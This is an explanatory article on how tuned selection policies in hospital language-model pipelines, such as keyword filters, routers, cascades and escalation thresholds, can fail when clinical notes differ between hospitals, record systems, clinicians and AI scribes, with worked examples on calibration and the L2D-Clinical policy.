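# How differences between clinical notes can degrade tuned selection policies in hospital language-model pipelines

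## What a selection policy does in a hospital language-model pipeline

A hospital language-model pipeline is software that takes text from patients' records, gives some of it to one or more language models, and returns something the hospital can use, such as a diagnosis for a cancer registry. A selection policy is any rule that determines which text a model reads, which model answers, or whether the pipeline accepts an answer, escalates it to a stronger model or sends it to a person. Developers usually include such rules instead of sending every word to the best available model and accepting every answer. They tend to tune the rules on notes from one hospital. Notes elsewhere differ in layout, length, wording and copied text, so a rule that worked well at the first hospital can work badly at another.

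### Records and notes

An electronic health record is a hospital's digital file on a patient. Part of it is structured data, such as laboratory values, drug orders and diagnosis codes. The rest is mostly clinical notes, the free text in which clinicians record what they saw, did and concluded. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrecLLM* that diagnosis codes often miss the details of a patient's condition, which is a large part of the reason for using a language model to read the notes.

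A patient's file can contain hundreds of documents. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 patients at the university hospital in Essen, Germany. The median patient had 52 documents after the removal of duplicates, which typically made up a third of a patient's file. One patient in a hundred had 937 or more.

A discharge summary is a clinician's account of a patient's hospital stay, written when the patient leaves. *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* (Qureshi, Martin and Peng, 2026) reports that the median discharge summary in MIMIC-IV, a public research collection from a single Boston hospital, is 2,175 tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of one.

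### One discharge summary, start to finish

Suppose a registry wants to know whether a patient's throat cancer has spread, and the answer sits in one sentence of a discharge summary.

Before any model runs, a filter determines which patients and notes enter the pipeline. *CARE-AD*, a system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from up to two decades of notes, filters by type of visit. It keeps only notes from primary care, neurology, memory clinics and other relevant settings, which keeps the computing manageable. *RxReduce*, which helps clinicians review prescriptions of stomach-acid drugs, filters notes by their writer's profession. Qu and colleagues' pipeline searches for terms such as "metastasis" and "metastatic". If nothing matches, it records that it found no relevant note, and the case never reaches the language model. A summary that mentions only "deposits in the liver" would be excluded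 unless that phrase was also on the list of search terms.

If the summary is kept, retrieval picks the passages the model will read. The keyword version in *PrecLLM* keeps each matching sentence and its two neighbours. The alternative version scores every sentence by how close its meaning is to the target and keeps the best ones above a set threshold. Qureshi and colleagues add a policy that switches between three ways of choosing sentences, depending on how many tokens the hospital is willing to pay for. With a small budget, it takes text from the top of the note; with a medium one, it penalises repetition; with a large one, it also rewards coverage of the whole document. Retrieval can help quality as well as cost. In their test on 100 MIMIC notes, summaries written from 512 selected tokens scored about as well as those written from the full note. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long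 Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports the same tendency for questions about patient records, except where the answer required reasoning across a long history.

The next selection policy is a router, which picks a model before any model has answered. In *MedRouter*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a router that scores each of six medical models between 0 and 1 for the question at hand. It consults every model that scores at least 0.5, or the top scorer if none does. They tested it on benchmark questions about medicine and medical images, so the results are little direct evidence about notes, but they give a sense of how hard it is to choose the right model. Using the best single model for each benchmark gave 43.6% accuracy, while a perfect choice for each question would have given 64.3%. The trained router, with a separate model composing the final answer,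 reached about 46%.

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the policy escalates a share of its answers, called the escalation rate, to a stronger model. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) simulated a cascade on 1,113 reports of mouth cancer from a single hospital in Kolkata. A small model filled in 25 fields per report and attached a probability to each answer. Answers with a probability below 0.94 went to a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 0.917 to 0.982, with an escalation rate of 38%.

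A selection policy can use signals other than the model's own probability to decide when to escalate. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) trained a second, very simple model to predict when the first one is wrong, using the first model's uncertainty, the length of the text, and whether words like "discontinued" or "improved" appear. On treatment outcomes drawn from MIMIC discharge summaries, the resulting policy escalated 16.8% of cases and beat both models it was choosing between. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), a small model drafts notes from synthetic consultations, and automated checkers grade each draft for accuracy, completeness and structure. Drafts that fail go to a larger model (62 of 250 in the paper's test).

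Last, a person may review the answer, usually under a policy that sets a cut-off for which answers need review. Such cut-offs are older than the current models. *Clinical Annotation Research Kit (CLARK)*, a 2020 tool for finding patients with a given disease, already let users accept confident classifications and check the rest by hand. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) rank yes-or-no answers by how far their probability lies from 0.5 and send those nearest 0.5 to a person. At the Essen hospital, clinicians check every extracted value against its source passage, which is safer and leaves no cut-off to tune but takes a lot of their time.

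### The full chain

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, combine a base model, a larger model and a human expert in one system. The base model answers, then either the same model or the larger one judges whether the answer is correct. The system takes the probability that the judging model gives to "yes" over "no". A statistical correction, fitted on 100 labelled examples, turns this probability into a confidence (the estimated chance that the answer is right) and an uncertainty (how unreliable that estimate is).

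The selection policy then applies three thresholds, which are the scores at which its decision changes. If the base model's uncertainty is too high, the question goes directly to the human. If the uncertainty is acceptable and the confidence is high enough, the system returns the base model's answer. If only the confidence is too low, the larger model generates a new answer. The system returns that answer unless the larger model's uncertainty is also too high, in which case the question goes to the human.

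To set three thresholds at once, the system needs a single number to minimise. Fanconi and van der Schaar use

risk = P(returning a wrong answer) + λ_c × (expected computing cost) + λ_a × P(handing over to the human).

The two λs are penalty weights. With λ_a at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, handing ten questions to a person counts as much as one wrong answer. All the tests used multiple-choice exam questions, not clinical notes. The cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on school science questions and Indian medical entrance exams, but it showed no clear gain on US medical board questions, probably because the confidence estimates there were poor.

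### Why hospitals want this

Selection policies appeal to hospitals largely because they save money. Commercial models are priced by the token, and hospitals produce notes all day. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) projects that removing duplicated text before the model reads it would save one large academic centre between $1.00 million and $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model's price and assuming one query per patient encounter. Cascades save money by calling the expensive model less often. Fatehi and colleagues cut spending on the larger model's drafts from $2.50 to $0.73 over 250 notes. That figure makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because the automated checking cost more than the drafting in both set-ups.

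Speed matters too. On the same desktop machine, the faster of Mallick and Roy's two small models took 15 seconds per report, while a conventional language model of equal accuracy took 61. People are slower still. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, the now-old GPT-4 needed 10 to 12 seconds for a record that would take a trained clinician 15 to 20 minutes. A cascade therefore loses some of the time saved whenever it sends an answer to human review.

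Privacy is another reason to use a selection policy. Many hospitals are unwilling or not allowed to send patient text to an outside company. Strong and colleagues could not submit their spine-scan reports to commercial models even for a comparison. A small model on the hospital's own machines avoids the problem, and a selection policy often makes that model good enough by giving it less to read or by catching its mistakes. But the whole pipeline has to stay local. In the system of Fatehi and colleagues, the drafting happens on site but the checkers run on an outside service, so the consultation text still leaves the hospital.

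### How developers tune a threshold

Developers tune the policy on held-out notes, which are labelled notes they keep out of model training. They run the pipeline on these notes and record each answer's score and whether the answer was right. Then, for each candidate threshold, they calculate how accurate the pipeline would have been and how much it would have escalated. They keep the threshold with the best trade-off between accuracy and escalation.

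In Mallick and Roy's figures, a hospital that accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.9 keeps 69.7% of all answers, and 97.7% of those are right. At 0.95 it keeps 60.0%, of which 98.9% are right. Per hundred answers, the stricter threshold lets through about one fewer error and sends about ten more answers to human reviewers. Fanconi and van der Schaar count one error as equal to ten hand-overs, which makes the two thresholds nearly equal. A hospital with scarcer reviewers would prefer 0.9, while one with a lower tolerance for mistakes would prefer 0.95. The best threshold therefore depends on the hospital's priorities as well as on the notes.

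Developers maximise different quantities when they tune a policy. Kondadadi and Ortega chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms but doesn't account for cost. Qureshi and colleagues set their two switch points by how many words the selected text shared with a physician's summary. A threshold can also rest on few examples. Kondadadi and Ortega had 278 validation examples from the discharge summaries, and a first model as good as theirs gets perhaps a few dozen of those wrong, so the policy has to learn mostly from those few errors.

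A threshold of 0.94 means that accepted answers are at least 94% likely to be right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(correct | stated probability = p) = p for every p, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 are correct. The common summary measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability and averages the gap between mean stated probability and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

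A low average calibration error can hide poor calibration on individual fields. The faster model in Mallick and Roy's study had an expected calibration error of only 0.026 over all fields. But on whether the cancer had invaded bone, it gave an average probability of 0.845 and was right half the time, because it never chose the option for specimens that contained no bone. Strong and colleagues raise a related concern about rare conditions. About 95% of the labels in their spine reports were negative, so the easy negatives dominated the measure and poor calibration on the positives had little effect on it.

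A tuned threshold can work without perfect calibration. If a model's confidence scores are consistently too high, tuning compensates by setting a higher cut-off. However, the relation between score and error must stay the same as it was on the held-out notes.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers tuned a system on and the data it processes in use. Here the difference is mostly between the source hospital, where developers tuned the policy, and the receiving hospital, which later uses it, though a single hospital's data can also shift over time. In what follows, x is a note and y is the correct answer to the question about it. Three things can then change, often together.

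In covariate shift, the notes change but the right answer for any given note stays the same. For example, the receiving hospital's discharge summaries might open with long medication lists and put the diagnoses at the end. A careful reader of the whole document would do equally well at either hospital, but a retrieval policy that takes text from the top until the budget runs out would do worse at the receiving hospital because it could miss the diagnoses.

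The frequency of the condition can change (label shift, or prevalence shift). For example, a phrase might turn up ten times as often in the notes of patients whose cancer has spread as in other patients' notes. At a cancer centre where 30% of patients have metastases, a patient whose note contains the phrase has an 81% probability of metastasis. At a general hospital where 3% do, the probability is 24%. A confidence score that was accurate at the cancer centre is therefore far too high at the general hospital, even though the wording is identical.

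The same words can also come to mean something else, so that the correct y for a given x changes. This is called concept shift. In cancer staging, for example, the seventh edition of the American manual defined a "T1" mouth tumour as no more than 2 cm across. The eighth edition added a limit on depth, so a small tumour that grows 8 mm into the tissue went from T1 to T2. A rule that takes "T1" to mean a shallow tumour is right about newer reports and sometimes wrong about older ones. Reports do not always include the edition, which was missing from 702 of Mallick and Roy's 1,113.

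People who agree on all this still disagree about what to do. Some think nobody should release a policy until it has passed a test, unchanged, at hospitals that had no part in building it. Others want each hospital to retune the thresholds on its own labelled notes, because they believe no single setting will suit every hospital. A third group thinks pipelines should rely less on tuned rules, by letting capable models read more of the record and leaving fewer decisions to a cut-off. Others would focus on monitoring, arguing that notes keep changing after any test and that only monitoring the policy in use will catch those changes.

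## How notes differ between hospitals, record systems and clinicians

Which of these groups is right depends partly on where notes differ. A test at several other hospitals should expose most problems if notes vary mostly from one hospital to the next, but it would miss many if notes vary as much between two doctors on the same ward, or between one year and the next.

The two notes below are invented. They describe the same patient, a man with throat cancer, at the same visit.

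> **Note A** (note type: "Oncology Progress Note")
>
> Subjective: Mr. R is a 64-year-old man who finished chemoradiation for throat cancer in August 2025. He has lost 5 kg since March and finds it harder to swallow. He has no pain. He dresses and bathes without help.
>
> Objective: Thin, comfortable. No enlarged lymph nodes in the neck. CT on June 2 showed two new lesions in the liver. Biopsy on June 9 showed squamous cell carcinoma.
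>
> Assessment: Throat cancer, now metastatic to the liver.
>
> Plan: Start pembrolizumab. Return in three weeks.

> **Note B** (note type: "ENT/Onc F/U")
>
> A/P: 1. OPSCC s/p CRT 8/25. PET 12/25 NED. Cont surveillance. 2. Liver deposits, bx + SCC. Start pembro. RTC 3 wks.
>
> Interval hx: Wt down 5 kg. Dysphagia worse.
>
> ROS: Constitutional: no wt loss. Resp: no cough. GI: no dysphagia.
>
> Function: Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No 06/12/2026. Dressing: Independent. Bathing: Independent.
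>
> Meds: omeprazole 20 mg daily, amlodipine 5 mg daily.
>
> Exam: NAD.

Note A follows the traditional SOAP order: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), then the assessment and the plan. Note B opens with the assessment and plan, an order called APSO. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy* (2022), a paper on neurology notes, reports that this order has grown in popularity. "OPSCC s/p CRT" means a squamous cell cancer of the throat after chemoradiation, and "NED" means no evidence of disease. The clinician copied that first item forward from December, when it was true. The symptom checklist under "ROS" is unchanged default text from a template, and it contradicts the line above it. Note A leaves out the patient's medicines, while Note B leaves out the neck examination and the absence of pain. Only Note A contains the word "metastatic".

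Researchers have measured most of these differences in real records. Almost all of that work describes the notes, and none of it tests a selection policy.

### Between hospitals

Hospitals name and lay out their notes differently. The eMERGE network, a group of American institutions that combine health records with genetic data, has tested the same text-searching programs at several of its sites. *Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (2023) lists differences in document names and basic note structure as reasons performance may vary between sites. A shared naming standard would solve only part of this problem, because two hospitals can use the same name for notes written on different templates.

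Note length differs even between hospitals with the same owner. *Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (2026) covers 1,412 heart procedure reports from Yale's health system, with a median length of 718 words. Reports from Yale New Haven Hospital were longer than those from two of the other hospitals. Complex procedures made up roughly 22% of the relevant reports at every site, so harder cases do not readily explain the extra length.

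*Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest look at a single kind of information. It covers functional status, which is a patient's ability to manage daily life, for example to dress, bathe, cook and handle money. The team drew 673 people from a long-running Mayo Clinic study of ageing and examined their records at an academic medical centre, a network of community health systems and a community hospital. The sample contained about 21 documents per patient from the network, 7 from the academic centre and fewer than 4 from the community hospital.

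Annotators marked every mention of functional status, and the team then looked for stock wording that came from templates and questionnaires. They found four kinds:

- a sentence stating that the patient "reports being able to complete the following tasks on their own", followed by a standard list;
- a similar sentence listing the tasks for which the patient needs help;
- questions with dated answers next to one-word entries, like the "Function" lines in Note B;
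- a physical therapist's form with goals, such as how much help the patient should need to get out of bed in seven days' time.

The community hospital had almost none of this. Its clinicians described patients in their own words.

The stock expressions also appeared in very different places. One of the two list sentences occurred only under the heading "System Reviews", while the other was spread over ten headings, most often "Instructions for continuing care". The questions and answers were nearly always under "Social History". The therapy goals had no section heading that the software could identify. One of the common note types was a "Dismissal Summary", which most hospitals would call a discharge summary. Fu and colleagues concluded that the contexts of these expressions overlapped little between institutions.

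That result is somewhat weaker evidence of differences between hospitals than it sounds. Three of the four expressions came from the academic centre and one from the network, so a good part of the contrast is between templates within one institution. Still, a rule that looks for functional status under "Social History" would have worked for one template at one hospital and little else.

### When the record system or the template changes

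The academic centre in that study replaced its record system, GE Centricity, with Epic in 2018. Both list sentences came from the old system, and the questions and answers came from the new one. The hospital still recorded the same thing about the same sort of patient, but in fragments instead of full sentences.

Fu and colleagues tested a standard tool that decides whether a note affirms or denies a finding. It extracts facts and is not a selection policy. The tool handled the list sentences but misclassified the questionnaire, because it processes one sentence at a time and the answer "No" comes after the sentence containing the question. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026) cites a similar result from two Mayo Clinic sites that changed record systems, where notes differed considerably in structure and meaning between the systems.

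Notes can change just as much while the software stays the same. Oregon Health & Science University in Portland has used Epic since 2006. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) measured 2.7 million of its outpatient notes and found that the median length grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. A selection policy that read only the first 500 words of each note would have read most notes in full in 2009 but cut most of them short in 2018. The share of the median note that was identical to the same author's previous note on that patient also rose over this period, from 47.9% to 58.8%.

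Hospitals sometimes try to make notes shorter. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (2023) describes new templates for general medicine across three campuses, which cut the average length of inpatient notes by 40%. Shorter notes are good for the clinicians who read them, but they are still a shift in the input to a threshold tuned on the older notes.

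### Specialties and individual clinicians

The share of note text that clinicians type varies by specialty. At the Portland hospital in 2018, they typed 33.8% of the text in primary care notes, 29.8% in surgical notes and 21.7% in notes from the other adult specialties. Notes from those other specialties had also grown fastest, by 84% in a decade, compared with 50% in primary care. *Patient Digital Engagement With After Visit Summary in Ambulatory Care* (2026) found that surgical specialists drew 63.6% of the text in patients' take-home instructions from templates, compared with 55.1% for primary care physicians.

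A clinician can use several methods to write a single note. In *Use and satisfaction with key functions* (2013), an older survey of primary care clinicians, about half usually typed the history as free text, while 57% used a template for the physical examination. Only 36% used one method throughout a note. The odds of using templates or stock phrases in at least two sections were 3.3 times as high for family doctors as for internists.

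Notes can differ more between individual clinicians than between specialties. Rule and colleagues estimated that trainees at the Portland hospital wrote notes 26% longer than other clinicians, after adjusting for year, specialty and type of visit. They also estimated that a clinician who joined the hospital in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar colleague who joined in 2005, even if both were writing in the same year and on the same software, though the reason is unclear.

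Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found a much wider gap in 60,127 daily progress notes from the same hospital's medical intensive care unit, written from 2017 to 2022. The median note by a resident (a doctor in specialist training) had 10,690 characters, compared with 1,922 for an attending physician (the senior doctor in charge). Because the record system logs the origin of every character, these notes can be compared with the outpatient notes that Rule and colleagues studied.

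| Notes at the Portland hospital | Entered directly | Copied | From templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient, all specialties, 2018 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Intensive care, attending physicians, 2017–2022 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Intensive care, residents, 2017–2022 | 16% | 50% | 34% |

By this measure, an attending physician's note from intensive care is more like an outpatient note than like a resident's note from the same unit. Copied text also rose from 42% of the residents' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. A developer who tuned a policy on attending physicians' notes could therefore see a large shift when applying it to residents' notes from the same unit.

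Some of what looks like personal style comes from the template. *Medical Student Note Quality on a Pediatrics Core Clerkship Differs by Service* (2023) compared medical students' notes on two templates in general paediatrics. The median length was 72 lines on the template made for students and 143 on the one made for residents. The students did not choose their templates at random, so the template may not explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains some of it.

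### Copied text and missing facts

Copied-forward text can be out of date, and it makes notes longer, which is one reason some developers remove duplicates before a model reads the record. In the Portland intensive care unit, a reviewer checked the copied parts of 173 resident notes against orders, test results and medication records. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 of the notes. About one in ten of the errors was a statement that had once been true, like the first item of the plan in Note B. These were more common in notes with a larger share of copied text.

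Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Omissions were no more frequent in notes with more copying, so copying may not be the cause. All of these figures depend on one reviewer's judgement.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024) compared clinical notes with transcripts of 49 video-recorded visits at five US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Most of the issues that patients had raised were missing from the notes. Four notes lacked a closing assessment and plan, and nine omitted when the patient should come back. Nearly half the notes contained information that the researchers could not verify.

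A fact missing from the notes is sometimes elsewhere in the record. At the academic centre that Fu and colleagues studied, nurses entered functional status in flowsheets, which are charts stored separately from the notes. A pipeline that reads only notes could miss the functional status of a patient whom a nurse had assessed that morning. At a hospital where nurses write functional status in their notes, its absence from the notes would be better evidence that nobody had assessed it.

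### AI scribes as a shift inside one hospital

An AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded conversation between clinician and patient. Introducing one can change a hospital's notes even when its patients, clinicians and record system stay the same.

Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) studied such a change at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group that adopted two scribes, Nuance DAX and Abridge. They analysed 6,026 outpatient notes, comparing each clinician's notes from before and after the change. With both products, the history of present illness (the account of the current problem) became longer. It also had longer sentences and clauses and less ambiguous words, and a language model could predict its text more easily. Changes in the assessment and plan were smaller and less consistent, probably because clinicians already wrote that section to a template. The effects also varied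 by vendor and by the clinician's role and specialty.

Comparing clinicians with themselves rules out the explanation that those who adopted scribes already had an unusual style, though other changes at the hospital over the same period could still account for the difference. If the vendor affects the notes, two hospitals with similar notes today could end up with different ones by buying different products.

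The effect of scribes on note length varies between studies. Mass General Brigham reports longer notes with AI scribes in a study of more than 198,000 emergency visits at four sites, but *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026), a review, cites a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues in which emergency notes became shorter.

The draft also differs from the final note. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 AI-drafted sections with the versions that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, signed. They counted lay and clinical terms before and after editing, using a dictionary that pairs the two. Clinicians mostly shortened the drafts, with lay terms falling by 28% and clinical terms by 29%. Only about 1.2% of the lay terms they deleted were directly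 swapped for a clinical equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

Clinicians differed greatly in how much they shortened the drafts. Of the 207 with enough notes to classify, 175 were moderate editors, who removed an average of 19 clinical terms per section. Another 28 removed an average of 142, which amounts to rewriting the draft, and four changed nothing. These profiles did not differ significantly between specialties. Notes produced with one scribe at one hospital can therefore have several styles, depending on who signs them. However, this comparison of drafts with final notes doesn't show whether a clinician's notes became more or less distinctive after the scribe was introduced.

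Editing also changes how certain a note sounds. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for words such as "likely" and "possible" in 62,811 pairs of drafted and final sections from University of California hospitals. In 84% of sections, the text that clinicians reworded had no hedging before or after the edit. In 4,803 sections, the reworded text gained hedging where the draft had none, and in 3,135 it lost all its hedging. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The shift towards doubt was stronger with one of the two vendors, but about the same in primary care as in the specialties.

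### Wording or content?

These studies show that notes differ, but not that the differences worsen a model's performance. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) report an experiment that separates the effect of AI wording from the effect of the content of AI-written notes.

The team took 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. For each admission, a "reader" model received all the notes except the discharge summary, in date order, and wrote an account of the stay. They compared this account with the one the patient's clinician had written.

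Then they padded the records with extra notes of roughly 200 words each. If the original record has W words and the padding is to make up a share d of the final one, this takes dW/(1 − d) words, so a share of one half doubles the record. The padding came in several forms:

- AI-written summaries of the patient's notes up to that point;
- passages copied from earlier notes, either problem lists or random snippets;
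- boilerplate with no facts about the patient;
- the copied problem lists again, reworded by the same AI model with their content intact.

The insertions went into the same positions each time. The copied text and boilerplate were the same length as the AI summaries, so record length alone could not explain a difference between them.

The AI summaries did the most harm. When they made up a quarter of the record, the accounts from all seven reader models resembled the clinician's less than they did with copied problem lists. Their scores on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale here of 0 to 100, were 0.66 to 1.13 points lower. When the summaries made up half the record, a judging model also rated the main reader's accuracy lower on a five-point scale, by 0.47 points compared with random snippets and 0.43 points compared with boilerplate. The effect is consistent but modest,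 about half as large as the variation between runs for a single account.

The reworded problem lists make it possible to divide this effect in two. The figures are for the main reader, in ROUGE-L points.

| Share of the record that is padding | Effect of AI wording (reworded minus copied) | Effect of AI-chosen content (AI summaries minus reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| 25% | −0.07 | −0.59 |
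| 50% | 0.00 | −0.92 |

Wording alone had no detectable effect on this measure. Across all eight measures and three amounts of padding, 2 of 24 comparisons were barely different from zero, about what chance would produce. The rewording was not trivial, as the median word overlap between a copied note and its reworded version was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The AI summaries led the reader to write more. When they made up a quarter of the record, the reader's accounts contained about four more claims than with copied text, and the share of claims that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share that the clinician's version contradicted barely changed. Much of the damage therefore looks more like padding carried over from the record than outright error. Small amounts of summary may even have helped, since the accuracy rating at a tenth of the record was slightly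 higher with summaries than with reworded text.

In a further experiment, a model reworded one passage of a record and added one diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in it, phrased as a possibility. The main reader repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Other readers repeated it in 2.5% to 31.2% of cases. The two readers with the highest accuracy ratings repeated it most often. Overall quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

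The readers were faithful to a misleading record. Their instructions told them to preserve any hedged finding in the notes, and in nearly every case they reported the diagnosis as a possibility rather than a fact. However, a clinician who checked 24 pairs of accounts judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those reached the reader's account, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

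The experiment suggests that a capable model may cope with a new style more easily than with a new selection of facts. By that reasoning, the stale "NED" in Note B is a bigger danger than the abbreviations around it. But Liu and colleagues varied only the wording of the inserted notes. They did not reorder sections, rename note types or swap full terms for abbreviations throughout a record. They also did not test a selection policy, and some policies respond to wording that a large model can ignore. For example, a keyword filter like the one Qu and colleagues use could keep Note A and discard Note B.

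The setting was artificial in other ways too. The records date from before language models wrote any notes, all the AI text was synthetic, and everything came from one hospital. A model can also write a decent summary even when some of the text it is given is irrelevant, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether a cancer has spread can depend on one sentence. Wording could matter more or less for such questions than it did for these summaries.

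## How a tuned policy fails on unfamiliar notes

A large model may handle unfamiliar wording well, but that helps little if the same wording causes the selection policy to send it the wrong notes. L2D-Clinical, which Kondadadi and Ortega tuned on discharge summaries, is a useful policy to examine because it is small and they published its main weights.

### Inside one learned policy

The task is to classify how a drug worked for a patient as "effective", "adverse" or "neutral". Each item is a drug and a disease from a discharge summary. ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical text, answers first and gives a probability for each option. L2D-Clinical then estimates how likely that answer is to be wrong. If the estimate reaches a threshold, GPT-5-nano answers instead.

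The estimate rests on 18 numbers, called features. Five describe ClinicalBERT's uncertainty, though the paper names only three of them. Confidence is the highest of the three probabilities, and margin is the gap between the top two. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the options:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If ClinicalBERT assigns the three options probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, confidence is 0.95, margin is 0.92 and entropy is 0.23. If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, confidence falls to 0.70 and margin to 0.50, while entropy rises to 0.80. The other 13 features describe the text, including its length on a logarithmic scale and whether words such as "discontinued", "improved" or "intolerance" appear.

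A logistic regression combines the features. It rescales each one by the mean and spread of the source hospital's data, multiplies it by a weight, adds everything up and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The paper gives five of the weights for this task:

| Feature | Weight | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.91 | more escalation |
| Margin | −0.68 | less escalation |
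| Confidence | −0.47 | less escalation |
| "Discontinued" appears | −0.44 | less escalation |
| Text length (log) | +0.31 | more escalation |

Kondadadi and Ortega fitted these weights on 278 validation items and chose the threshold that gave the whole cascade the highest F1 on validation data. On 279 test items, F1 was 0.887 for ClinicalBERT alone, 0.967 for GPT-5-nano alone and 0.980 for the cascade, which escalated 16.8% of items. The reported accuracies imply about 15 errors for ClinicalBERT, 9 for GPT-5-nano and 4 for the cascade, so the policy made only about five fewer errors than sending every item to GPT-5-nano, the stronger model. Elsewhere, the paper puts ClinicalBERT's error rate at 18%, which would mean 50 errors.

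Because errors were rare, Kondadadi and Ortega fitted the logistic regression with balanced class weights, which make the few errors count as much in total as the many correct answers. This stops the regression from predicting "no error" every time, but it also inflates the scores. If ClinicalBERT is wrong 5.4% of the time, an item with a true 10% risk of error gets a score of roughly 0.66. Kondadadi and Ortega describe logistic regression as giving well-calibrated probabilities, but that can't be right with these class weights. A threshold on such a score works only while errors are about as common as they were in the validation data.

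The policy also predicts only whether ClinicalBERT is wrong, not whether GPT-5-nano would be right. This hardly mattered in Boston, where GPT-5-nano was right about 97% of the time. At a hospital where the notes lead both models to make errors, the policy would keep escalating items that GPT-5-nano also gets wrong.

### What the test left out

All of these notes come from MIMIC-IV. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes them, identifies their source as one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The policy is tested on new items, but they come from the same hospital, with the same templates and record system, as the notes used to tune it.

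The labelling also makes the test easier. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, labelled 3,321 candidate items, and Kondadadi and Ortega kept the 2,782 on which they agreed. A human expert checked 139 of the kept labels and accepted every one, so the labels are probably good. But the 539 discarded items are likely to include many of the ambiguous ones, which a policy for escalating hard cases is largely meant to handle. If the cascade got 20% of the discarded items wrong, its error rate over all the candidates would be about 4.4%, compared with 1.4% on the test set.

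Correcting separately for the missing labels and the change of hospital may not be enough. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) fitted a prediction rule on intensive care records from one hospital and estimated its performance at three others, where doctors also differed in which patients they tested. Methods that adjusted for only one of the two problems could misstate the rule's performance, and so could simple combinations of the adjustments. The study used structured data and a clinical model rather than notes and a selection policy, but L2D-Clinical also has missing labels and a change of hospital.

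### The same features at another hospital

Kondadadi and Ortega did not run L2D-Clinical on a second hospital's notes. The reasoning below is based on its design and is not a finding. The numbers are invented, except for weights taken from the table.

Unfamiliar notes could shift the uncertainty features in either direction. Heavy abbreviation might make ClinicalBERT's predictions less certain, which raises entropy and sends more items to GPT-5-nano. This costs money but does little harm. Alternatively, ClinicalBERT might rely too heavily on one familiar phrase and give a wrong answer with high confidence. Entropy would then also be low and the margin wide, because all three features come from the same probabilities and so cannot act as checks on one another.

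A difference in text length can change whether the policy escalates an item. Suppose the receiving hospital's texts are twice as long because of copied-forward text, and that the logarithm of length had a standard deviation of 0.5 at the source hospital. Doubling the length adds 0.69 to the logarithm, or 1.4 standard deviations. With a weight of 0.31 per standard deviation, this multiplies the policy's estimated odds of an error by about 1.5. An item that would have scored 0.40 now scores 0.51. If the threshold were 0.50, the policy would escalate the item because of text that has nothing to do with the drug.

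ClinicalBERT processes at most 512 tokens, so it may miss the relevant sentence in a longer text, and its uncertainty is based only on the part it processes. The length feature would correctly make the policy more likely to send longer texts to GPT-5-nano, but its weight was tuned on notes from a hospital where length may have had little to do with missing text.

"Discontinued" has a negative weight because the Boston notes that contain it tend to state the outcome explicitly, and ClinicalBERT handles explicit statements well. Another hospital's template might print the heading "Discontinued medications" in every summary. If the word appeared in a fifth of the texts at the source hospital, its presence would lower the estimated odds of an error by a factor of three, so an item that would have scored 0.60 would score 0.33. The policy would then accept more of ClinicalBERT's answers because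 of a heading that is unrelated to how well the drug worked. Where doctors write "d/c'd", the feature would miss it, and the policy can accept fewer answers as a result. The abbreviation "d/c" is also ambiguous, since it can mean "discharged".

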